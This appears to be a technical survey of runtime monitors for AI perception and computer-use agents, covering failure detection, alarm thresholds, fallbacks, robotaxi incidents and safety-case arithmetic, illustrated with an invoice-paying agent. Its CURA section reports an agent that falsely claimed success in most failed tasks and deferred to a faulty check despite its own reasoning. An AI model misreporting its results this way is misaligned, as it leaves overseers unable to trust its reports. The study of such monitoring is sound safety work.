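For such failures, a separate VLM receives the robot's camera images as a video. Its prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit, and it outputs "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough to detect that a robot is making no progress. In simulated and physical tasks, the two monitors together detected more than 97% of failures, 18% more than either did alone.

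STAC works better on some models than on others. *SAFE* (2025) compares methods, including STAC, on vision-language-action models, which are VLMs adapted to produce robot movements. STAC had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on one model but only 0.47 to 0.48, slightly below chance, on another with the same set of tasks.

*SAFE* shows only which kinds of self-uncertainty are worth comparing with an external monitor, because its main comparison does not include one. Its detector is a small network that computes a failure score from the model's internal activity and adds it up over time. The detector had an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks absent from its training data, while token probabilities and entropy reached only 0.54 to 0.62 on the two models that provide them. A company that tested an external monitor against token probabilities alone would therefore be using a weak baseline.

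Later detectors also take their evidence from the robot's own model. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines unusual internal activity with disagreement between successive plans, and needs no examples of failure. The detector in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) slightly changes the model's weights and measures how much its actions change. Of these four designs, only Sentinel includes an external monitor.

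### Agents that report success

A computer-use agent usually ends a task by stating whether it has succeeded. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful these reports are on 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent, built on Qwen3.7-plus, completed 290 tasks in full and failed 71. It claimed success in 64 of the 71 failures and never used its tool for reporting failure. Its success claims were right 80.7% of the time, barely above its overall completion rate of 80.3%, so they were almost useless to the user. Treating a missing claim as a sign of failure would have caught only seven failures, and in six of those the agent had run out of steps.

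The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the agent to report failure only for unrecoverable errors and not to question an earlier check of whether the task was possible. That check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the check. A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, but more than half of its claims of success were wrong.

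Kumar and colleagues' monitor, also called CURA, watches the run from outside. It reads the screenshots, actions, timing, number of tokens and written reasoning. At each step it combines six signals into a score S and updates a running total:

W = max(0, previous W + S − 0.5).

CURA raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using successful runs only. For a false-alarm limit of 10%, the threshold is 16.97. If every step scores 1.5, W grows by 1 per step and the alarm comes at step 17. At this threshold, CURA caught 42% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 6.6% of the successful runs. Half of the alarms that caught a failure came at least 31 steps before the end of the run.

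A failure that ends after ten steps would have to score about 2.2 on every step to reach the threshold, so CURA misses many short failures. It caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that used several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of five in the word processor and media player. If the invoice agent read £7,150 instead of £1,150 and paid at once, its behaviour would not look unusual.

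CURA is a separate program, but much of its evidence comes from the acting model. In detecting failed runs, the total number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.80, phrases such as "going in circles" in the reasoning had 0.76, and the difference between the next screenshot and a simple prediction of it had 0.74. Only the screenshot signal depends mainly on what happened on the screen. CURA therefore succeeds partly by using a different form of self-uncertainty, inferred from how the model works through a task instead of from asking it for a verdict.

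A purely external judge did worse. Kumar and colleagues asked a cheap language model whether a single screenshot violated expectations, and its AUROC was 0.497, which is chance. But one screenshot is very little evidence. The verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gets the full list of actions and the most relevant screenshots for each success criterion, because the sign of failure may appear briefly in a single screenshot in the middle of a long task. A fair test would give the external judge as much evidence as that verifier gets.

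The test's measure of self-uncertainty was also limited, because Kumar and colleagues accessed the main model through its provider and couldn't read its internal activity. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that internal activity can be more informative than anything in the output. A method that used it predicted success best in all nine combinations of model and environment. An average of token probabilities was the weakest predictor. Kumar and colleagues could read the token probabilities of UI-TARS, and their best score based on these probabilities separated true from false claims of success with an AUROC of 0.69.

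A stated confidence can also be more informative than a claim of success. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked eight models that control agents in physical settings to judge their own progress. The models were generally overconfident, but their confidence separated right from wrong judgments with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.93. All eight were worse at judging the effect of a single step than at judging overall progress. This is a problem for the invoice agent because a single click can do the damage.

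An agent's stated confidence also depends on how the developer asks for it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Calibration was best when the prompt asked the agents to look for bugs in the work. Estimates made before a task also tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant.

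Even when an agent acts on a check of its own work, too many errors may remain. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that work through text commands checked their results more than 99% of the time, but many wrong results passed these checks. When a check correctly found an error, the agents repaired it only about half the time.

### Equal false alarms, equal compute and unseen conditions

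Any monitor can catch every error by flagging everything, so a comparison has to hold false alarms equal. The CURA study calibrated alarms based on tokens and steps the same way as its own monitor.

| False-alarm limit | Failures caught by CURA | Caught by token alarm | Caught by step alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

For CURA, the researchers set the threshold on one part of the successful runs and checked the false-alarm rate on another. For the other two alarms, they used the same successful runs for both steps, which puts CURA at a slight disadvantage. When they used the same runs for both steps with CURA too, it caught 28% of failures at the strictest limit, about as many as the token alarm. For finished runs, CURA's AUROC was 0.83 and the token count's was 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer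 would learn little from AUROC about which alarm to use at a 5% limit.

Comparing monitors at equal false-alarm rates can also expose a bad monitor that looks cautious. In one experiment in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) built two monitors for an image classifier, using the same detection method and the same rule for setting the threshold. One used features from the classifier and the other used features from an autoencoder. The test images included some with altered brightness, and the classifier was wrong on about 32% of them.

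The autoencoder monitor caught 57% of the errors but rejected 45% of the correct answers. The classifier's features rejected only 23% of the correct answers but also caught only 23% of the errors. The second monitor was no better than random flags, and the first only slightly better. (These percentages follow from the paper's figures, which are shares of all images.)

Compute time depends on the hardware. On a desktop processor, Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, SelfOracle took 12.8, and dropout took 13.6 to 46.9. The rover took ten pictures a second, which left 0.1 seconds for each. The ensemble of ten needed slightly more than that, dropout needed 0.175 seconds, and one type of autoencoder needed 0.011. If a company samples its rented VLM ten times, a fair comparison would give the external monitor the same budget, for example to run a stronger model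 that reads the invoice once.

A monitor also needs to be tested in conditions that its developers didn't use to build it. *SAFE* tested a measure of how far the robot model's internal activity was from past examples. In one simulator, the measure's AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.53 on new ones. The AUROC of the simplest version of *SAFE*'s own detector fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. An external monitor can have the same problem. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model but kept CURA unchanged, CURA's AUROC fell to 0.72 and its false-alarm rate tripled. Replacing the model in a company's invoice agent could have the same effect.

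### Safety gained and availability lost

Even a monitor that detects errors well may do little for safety once it is part of a system. Guerin and colleagues therefore measure what happens to the whole system. Let S be a score for how safe the outcome is and M a score for how much of its job the system does. Averaged over a test set,

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor),

residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor),

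availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

The test covered 53 simulated runs of an emergency braking system. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare or another disturbance affected the image. The external monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. If it raised an alarm, the car stopped for the rest of the run.

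The monitor performed well on single images. It caught about three-quarters of the images on which the detector made a mistake and rejected a correct result in only 6.5% of all images. It performed much worse over whole drives. Without the monitor, 15% of runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced the time the car was moving by 80%, because one false alarm early in a run was enough to end the run.

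False alarms can make a system less safe. In another of Guerin and colleagues' examples, a drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor rejects places it classifies as unsafe. If the monitor wrongly rejects the only safe one, the drone has to come down by parachute wherever it is. For some images, the monitor's safety gain was negative.

For the invoice agent, S could be the amount of money not sent to the wrong place and M the number of invoices paid on time. A monitor that held a fifth of all payments for a person to check might be worth having if it stopped most of the expensive mistakes. Neither AUROC nor F3 can show this, because both count a £50 error the same as a £10,000 one.

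### When both monitors miss the same error

Since the two kinds of monitor use different evidence, a developer may want both. As with a camera and a lidar, the benefit depends on how often they miss the same errors. If monitors 1 and 2 miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the model's self-uncertainty signal and an external monitor each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of errors. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, which may seem modest, both miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%, almost four times as many. A faint scan could easily cause such a correlation, because it makes the model's reading less reliable and also leaves less evidence for a monitor that reads the same scan.

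Knowing how many failures each monitor detects still leaves a wide range for how many both miss. In Ayerdi and colleagues' simulator test, SelfOracle missed 21% of the failures caused by faulty networks and MarMot's contrast test missed 12%. The share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 12%, and would be about 2.5% if the misses were independent.

Sentinel provides some evidence that its two monitors tend to miss different failures. The better monitor alone caught about 79% of failures if "18% more" means percentage points, or about 82% if it means a relative increase. It therefore missed roughly one failure in five, and the other monitor missed at least as many. If the misses were independent, at least 3% to 4% or so of failures would have escaped both monitors, but fewer than 3% did. This fits the design, since Agia and colleagues chose the VLM to detect the failures that STAC can't.

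The runway test by Dario and colleagues allows a more direct calculation of how much the monitors' misses overlap. The two external monitors missed 77% and 80% of the runway detector's errors, and the monitor that used the detector's internal features missed 80%. If the misses were independent, 49% of the errors would go undetected by all three. The actual share was 52%, so the misses overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. The same was true of the monitors' false alarms.

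The usual rule is to stop if either monitor raises an alarm. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the pair's combined rate can reach 10%, so a fair test compares the pair with a single monitor that is also allowed a 10% rate. A developer could instead require both alarms before stopping, which reduces false alarms but lets an error through if either monitor misses it. If each monitor misses 10% of errors, 19% get through when the misses are independent and 16.3% when their correlation is 0.3. Correlated misses therefore help slightly under this rule, but they are harmful under the usual one, where an error gets through only if both monitors miss it.

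Adding more signals can also make a combined score worse. CURA's score from eight signals had an AUROC of 0.828 on finished runs, and adding six more lowered it to 0.811. The 71 failures in the data were too few to learn weights for 14 related signals.

Overlap is especially hard to measure in small samples. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of errors. In a test with 100 errors, the expected number missed by both is one if the monitors are independent and about four if their correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, there is still an 11% chance that the test will contain at most one shared miss. A company that tested both monitors on 100 misread invoices could conclude that their misses were independent when they were not.

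## From alarm to fallback behaviour

Once a developer has chosen a monitor, software has to turn its scores into actions. Suppose the motorway assistant's glare monitor gives every camera frame a score from 0 (clear) to 1 (blinded), ten times a second. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever the score reaches 0.6, but one bright reflection from a lorry would trigger the alarm, and sun flickering through trees could switch it on and off several times a second.

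### From a score to a degraded state

Smoothing solves the problem of the reflection. The software can keep a running average,

s_t = 0.2x_t + 0.8s_{t−1},

where x_t is the newest score and s_{t−1} the previous average. If the scores have been steady at 0.1 and a single frame scores 0.9, the average rises only to 0.26. If the camera stays blinded, the average passes 0.6 at the fifth frame. That delay of half a second uses up about a quarter of the 1.9 seconds the car has before it must brake.

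The developer can handle the flickering sun with hysteresis, which means setting separate levels for entering and leaving the degraded state. The car might enter the state at 0.6 and leave it only after the average has stayed below 0.4 for three seconds. Averages of 0.62, 0.57, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.61 would then cause one alarm instead of the three that a single threshold of 0.6 would cause. The car stays slow a little longer than necessary, but this is usually a minor drawback.

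The invoice agent should not smooth scores across invoices, because one faint scan is a poor guide to the next and averaging would dilute the one bad score that matters. The degraded state should persist from one invoice to the next only for conditions that the invoices share. For example, if the browser's zoom has changed, every click is suspect until a program confirms that the zoom is back at 100%.

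The response can also depend on how much is at stake. If a payment of L pounds has a probability p of being wrong, and a check costs c, the check is worth its cost when

p > c/L.

Suppose a check costs £2 in staff time and a wrong payment loses the whole amount. A check is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 4% for a £50 payment, or above 0.02% for a £10,000 payment. To show that a group of payments has an error rate below 0.02%, the company would need about 15,000 of them without a mistake, so it should probably check every large payment, whatever the monitor's score.

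### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

A developer has to set the threshold before knowing every condition the monitor will meet. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters for 24 monitors of image classifiers. Each monitor faced nine threats, including blur, objects of a kind the classifier had never learned, and images altered by an attacker. For each threat, the researchers chose the threshold on four different collections of images:

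- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and images with the threat in question
- ordinary images and images with the other eight threats
- ordinary images and images with all nine threats

They then tested the monitor on new images, some ordinary and some with the threat in question.

The second collection gave the best thresholds. When the developer did not know the threat, adding the other eight threats was no better than using ordinary images alone, provided the rule for picking the threshold was suitable. Adding the other eight to the right threat made the results worse. In an example that Dang and colleagues examined closely, mixing threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers, so the threshold that suited the mixture did not suit the threat.

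The researchers settled on the threshold that maximizes √(recall × specificity), where specificity is the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. They had first tried maximizing F1, which combines precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments this gave a threshold that rejected every test image. The usual threshold in research, which accepts 95% of correct answers, also did worse than their rule on measures that balance errors caught against correct answers rejected.

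The study compares ranks over 216 cases, so it shows which collection usually performs best but not by how much. Its classifiers sorted small pictures, which is much simpler than reading a screen. Still, the result suggests that a company should use its hazard table to set thresholds. A company worried about faint scans, for example, should tune the monitor on faint scans, and it may need a different threshold for pop-ups. SafeGround's later abstention rule also depends on its calibration data, because its limit on errors holds only if new clicks resemble the calibration clicks.

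### How many alarms are real

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 clicks and 2% of them are wrong. A monitor catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct clicks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct clicks | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms (27%) are for wrong clicks, because correct clicks outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. The monitor is still useful because only 0.2% of the clicks it accepts are wrong, compared with 2% of all clicks.

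If a person needs two minutes for each alarm, 670 alarms take 22 hours. The company can cut this time by checking only the clicks that are hard to undo. Suppose an invoice takes 20 clicks and only "Pay" is hard to undo. The 10,000 clicks then include 500 payments. At the same rates, 10 payments are wrong, the monitor catches nine of them, and it raises about 25 false alarms. Staff get 34 alarms instead of 670 and finish in a little over an hour.

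The share of alarms that are real is still 27%, so each alarm is no more believable than before. The monitor also no longer checks the other 9,500 clicks, 190 of which are wrong, so the check at "Pay" has to cover the supplier and invoice number too.

The company can make the alarms more believable by running an automatic second check before it involves a person. Suppose this check dismisses 80% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real ones. If the monitor covers all 10,000 clicks, staff now receive 162 real alarms and 98 false ones, so 62% are real. But 38 wrong clicks now get through, compared with 20 before.

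### Fallbacks for cars and agents

Most fallbacks for a car have a counterpart for an agent.

| Car | Agent | Example for the invoice agent | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down to gain time | Look again | Take a new screenshot once the queue has stopped moving | The screen keeps changing |
| Slow down until the visible distance is enough | Zoom in | Enlarge the amount on the scan | The scan never contained the detail |
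| Rely on another sensor | Use another data source | Read the amount from the supplier's electronic invoice | Both sources contain the same mistake |
| Restrict functions, for example by refusing to change lanes | Take only reversible actions | Save drafts but pay nothing | Nobody releases the drafts |
| Hand over to the driver | Ask a person | Send the scan and the proposed payment to a colleague | Nobody answers in time |
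| Reach a minimal risk condition | Stop and restore a consistent state | Cancel the unfinished payment and return the invoice to the queue | Part of the payment has already gone through |

The agent can try the first three without disturbing anyone, but each needs a limit. Without one, an agent that cannot read a smudged digit might zoom in on it forever. For example, the developer could allow two more looks and then have the agent save a draft and ask.

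### UI-Zoomer's second look

In *UI-Zoomer*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a fallback of this kind for clicks. The agent's model first uses random sampling to propose eight boxes around the target. The software measures how much each pair of boxes overlaps, as a share of the area the two cover together, and averages this over all pairs. It then adds the model's average token probability to get a score S between 0 and 2. If S is above a threshold, the agent clicks on the box that agrees best with the others. Otherwise, the software crops the screenshot around the proposed boxes, enlarges the crop and asks the model once more. The crop is larger when the boxes disagree more.

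Using an enlarged view of the screenshot raised UI-Venus-7B's accuracy on the professional software in ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.0% to 61.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 27.6% to 41.0%. With the full screenshot, UI-Venus-7B scored only 58.2% on a measure that normally counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts is right, so the enlarged view probably revealed some targets that repeated guesses would have missed. On the everyday screens of ScreenSpot-v2, where UI-Venus-7B was already right 94.0% of the time, the gain was 0.9 percentage points.

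Zooming in for a second look can also do harm. When Tang and colleagues set the threshold so high that nearly every click on ScreenSpot-v2 triggered a zoom, accuracy fell below that of the agent without zoom, and the run took almost twice as long. A crop removes the surroundings that help a model tell one button from another. False alarms can therefore reduce accuracy even when no person has to deal with them.

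The threshold that gives the best accuracy may also be too lenient for payments. If four of the eight boxes are on "Save draft" and four are on "Submit", with perfect overlap within each group, the average overlap is 24/56, or 0.43. With an average token probability of 0.9, S is 1.33. This exceeds the threshold of 1.0 used for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the software would choose between the two buttons by token probability without zooming in. Even when it does zoom in, the software doesn't check the model's confidence afterwards, so the agent always clicks somewhere. The crop also comes from the original screenshot, so it cannot show whether the screen has changed.

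### RecAgent's rollbacks and questions

*Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes RecAgent, a phone agent with two other fallbacks. After each action, a model compares the old and new screens. If the action failed, the agent returns to the previous state, removes the control it chose from the list of options and tries another. If the action succeeded, a model decides whether the agent needs to ask the user something. When ordering a coffee, for example, the agent asks how sweet the drink should be.

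RecAgent succeeded 47.8% of the time on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, compared with 40.5% for the agent it builds on. With rollback alone, the success rate was 42.1%, which is about two more tasks than the original agent completed. The rest of the gain came from a filter that shows the agent only the most relevant controls, and from using the filter and rollback together.

None of these results involve questions to the user. Hao and colleagues left the questions out of their benchmark tests, so the only evidence for them is the coffee example. Missing preferences also trigger questions more than poor images do. An agent that confidently reads £7,150 has no reason to ask about the amount. And because the agent asks after an action, the question would have to come before the click on "Pay" to protect a payment. Rollback has a similar limit, since going back a page doesn't reverse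 a payment.

### When stopping is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that the remaining risk may still be higher than people accept. For example, stopping in a traffic lane may be the lowest-risk option available to a car and still leave it in danger.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed. Taxis waited in the road for an answer. The company eventually paused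 the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

More than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county transport authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA, 2026). At least three hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

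Each request for confirmation was reasonable on its own, but the power cut made hundreds of cars uncertain at the same time. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If 1,500 cars sent requests at once and each took a minute to answer, the 70 operators would need about 21 minutes to answer them all. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

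Waymo responded by also giving its cars data about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively and avoid unnecessary stops. But a car can also be too ready to continue. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from freeways because Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then recalled its software to correct how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. There is no known link between these incidents and the update for power cuts. Still, a developer who changes a threshold to prevent one kind of failure has to test for the other.

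A fallback can also go wrong because it too relies on perception. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. According to NHTSA, its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m). Pulling over made the injuries worse here, though it would have been the better choice for many of the cars in the power cut.

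On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), which doesn't say whether the cars stopped as a precautionary fallback or broke down. Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions online videos in which other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

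*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a Tesla with driver assistance engaged was stationary in a live freeway lane when another vehicle hit it, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla redacted its account of both crashes in its reports to the regulator. The crashes show that it is dangerous to be stationary in a live lane, but they don't show why the cars stopped, which may have been because of a fallback, a false detection, something the driver did or another fault.

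### A half-finished payment

Stopping the invoice agent partway through a payment can also cause errors. Suppose the agent marks an invoice as paid in the accounts and then sends the money through a separate payment service. If a monitor stops the agent between these two steps, the accounts show a payment that never happened. The supplier waits for its money, and the duplicate check may block anyone who tries to send it. If the steps run in the opposite order, the money leaves but the invoice still looks unpaid, so the next run may pay it again.

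The best solution is to make both steps a single transaction, in which either both take effect or neither does. Databases offer this, but it is often impossible when two companies run the two systems. In that case, the agent's software can give each payment a unique reference before the first step, and the payment service can refuse a second payment with the same reference. After an interruption, the software looks up the reference in both systems and completes or cancels whatever is unfinished. It should not rely on the last screenshot, which may have caused the alarm.

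It also helps to place the checks where the agent can stop safely. If the monitor examines the supplier, amount and invoice number before the first step, the agent can stop with nothing to undo. After the first step, finishing the second may be safer than stopping. Even an early stop causes a problem if the open invoice stays locked and a colleague can't pay it by hand before the 6 p.m. deadline.

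### Handing over to a person

A person who receives an alarm has to work out what is happening before making a decision. In driving simulators, people who were not watching the road often need several seconds to take the wheel, and longer to drive steadily again. An office worker supervising an agent usually has more time but may need more context. If the alarm comes 30 minutes into a 40-minute task, the person has to find out which invoice is open, what the agent has already entered and what caused the alarm. A summary from the agent can speed this up, but if the agent has misread something, the summary may repeat the error.

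How the software requests confirmation matters for the same reason. If it displays "Pay £7,150?", a busy person may glance at the smudged scan, see a 7 and agree. The software could instead enlarge the scan, have the person type the amount, and only then compare it with the agent's reading. This takes a few seconds longer but gives the company a second reading that the agent's answer has not influenced.

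Reaching a person can take longer than making the decision. KQED reports that during the San Francisco power cut, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. A state law now requires such hotlines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds. The fire department said that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so a fallback to a person works only if that person can act.

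Frequent false alarms also cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. The best-known example is in hospitals, where most alarms from patient monitors need no treatment and staff learn to ignore them. In the 10,000-click example, a reviewer who approved every flagged click without looking would be right 73% of the time. Suppose alarm fatigue leads reviewers to stop only 80% of the wrong clicks that the monitor flags. Of the 200 wrong clicks, the monitor flags 180 and the reviewers stop 144, so the system stops 72% of wrong clicks instead of 90%.

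Such a loss doesn't appear in tests of the monitor alone. Even Abrich's test on hospital administration tasks, which had many unnecessary stops, doesn't show how staff would treat the alarms after a month. A company can measure this by adding some payments with known errors to the review queue and counting how many its staff stop. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures their screeners check.

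The company also has to plan for alarms that arrive together. If a software update changes the zoom overnight, the agent may raise an alarm on every one of the next day's 500 invoices, just as the power cut caused hundreds of taxis to send help requests at once. A rule that pauses the whole queue after, say, five alarms with the same cause would let staff deal with that cause instead of reviewing 500 invoices.

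## How a monitor supports a safety case

An AUROC of 0.95 for detecting misread invoices doesn't by itself make the invoice agent acceptably safe. A monitor would have that AUROC if it ranked 95% of the errors above every correct reading and the other 5% below every correct reading. If that 5% consisted of smudged digits in large payment amounts, the company could catch them only by stopping every payment.

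AUROC also doesn't depend on how often the agent receives a bad scan, how serious a missed error is, or what happens after an alarm. A safety case has to connect all of these to the harm.

### The risk product

For errors on degraded images, the connection is a product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(degraded) × P(error | degraded) × P(missed | error) × P(harmful | missed).

Each probability is conditional on the previous ones. Suppose 1% of the invoice agent's scans are degraded, the model misreads 50% of those, the monitor misses 10% of the misreadings, and 5% of the missed ones do harm. The last figure is low because the accounting software rejects some wrong values and others, such as a misread street name, are harmless. Multiplying the four gives 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 2.5 harmful payments in 100,000. At 500 payments a day, that is one every 80 working days.

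The monitor's miss rate must be measured on images like those the model fails on. If severe degradation raises the miss rate from 10% to 80%, the risk becomes eight times higher, at 20 in 100,000, or one harmful payment every ten working days. A test on slightly faint scans would not show this increase.

Real scans vary in how badly they are degraded. Suppose one degraded scan in ten is severe, the model misreads 90% of these, and the monitor misses 80% of the misreadings. The severe scans then cause 3.6 harmful payments in 100,000, while the milder ones cause 2.25.

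The product also leaves out errors on clear images. If the model misreads one clear scan in 1,000, and the monitor misses them all because it only measures image quality, these errors add about 5 harmful payments in 100,000, which is twice the original figure.

### Linking hazards to perception requirements with ISCaP

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found a similar gap in safety cases for cars. One template had a sample claim that limited crashes to 89 per million miles, and another that a detector identified traffic lights in 87% of images, but no argument showed how missed traffic lights affected the crash rate. Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), supplies that argument. For each dangerous scenario, it calculates

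risk limit = crash rate × misperception rate × exposure.

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The misperception rate is the chance that perception fails dangerously during the scenario, and the crash rate is the chance that such a failure ends in a crash. The total limit is the sum of the limits for all scenarios plus a residual for scenarios the analysis missed.

In the worked example, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle and scans for it with lidar ten times a second. One missed frame is harmless because the tracking software drops a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. Physics calculations and simulation showed that a crash then requires about five more frames without braking. The dangerous event is therefore at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

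The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%. At those limits, if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of scenes, and the detector did slightly better in them, but they account for 89% of the calculated misperception rate because the test had only 67 crowded frames, which raised their upper limit. More test data could lower the calculated risk considerably without any change to the detector.

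At ten frames a second, the final limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame allows one crash in about 126 hours of driving. The true crash rate may be much lower, since Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped vehicle at every junction and a crash after every 14 misses. But a limit that allows a crash every few weeks of commercial driving would not justify putting the car on the road.

The calculation could also be too optimistic, because misses may not be independent. As Salay and colleagues point out, a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If it never recognizes 1% of vehicles, the misperception rate is at least 1%, about 100 times the calculated rate.

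The invoice agent has no tracking software to correct a bad reading, so one wrong digit in the amount can be enough to cause the hazard. ISCaP counts only misperceptions that could cause the hazard being assessed. The company should therefore measure errors in the amount, supplier and invoice number on faint scans, rather than the share of all characters that the model reads correctly.

### Uncertainty wrappers

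The risk product needs error rates for particular conditions. An uncertainty wrapper estimates them from outside the model. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built one for a network that recognizes traffic signs:

1. A decision tree divides images by quality factors such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. Each final branch, called a leaf, contains images with similar error rates.
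2. On separate calibration images, the program counts the errors in each leaf and calculates an upper limit on the error rate with 99.9% confidence.
3. In use, the wrapper finds the leaf for a new image and reports its limit.

A full wrapper also estimates the chance that the model is outside its operating domain, for example by checking whether the car is in Germany. Groß and colleagues left this part out because all their test images were inside the domain.

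The network misread 7.9% of single images. When the software took a majority vote over successive images of the same sign, an extended wrapper could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of cases. The extended wrapper also uses how well the network's successive answers agree, so it combines external evidence with self-uncertainty.

The same test shows that assuming independence can greatly understate the error rate. If errors on ten successive images were independent, a majority vote would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. It was wrong 3.7% of the time, because dirt or fog affects all ten images. The guarantee may be weaker than 99.9% for a similar reason. The calibration images came from only 392 original series, each of which the researchers altered in 28 ways, so many are closely related.

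Wrappers also work outside vehicles, and *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies one to numeric medical data. For invoices, the tree might use resolution, contrast and the supplier's layout. Like a context monitor, the wrapper can't detect a single smudged digit on an otherwise clean scan, but it can supply rates for the safety case.

### CUBICS and failure rates by situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) updates such rates with data from operation. It divides the operating domain into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and counts successes and failures separately for each. After r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). If the system is only 80% sure which situation it is in, the method adds 0.8 of the observation to that situation's count and divides the rest among the others.

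The table shows how well an object detector found people in street photographs.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

A developer who saw only the first row would expect the detector to find about two people in three, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found fewer than one in four. With 22 observations, the true recall in those conditions could be between about 10% and 44%. Even 44% is far below the average, so the developer can exclude fog at dawn or dusk from the operating domain while collecting more data.

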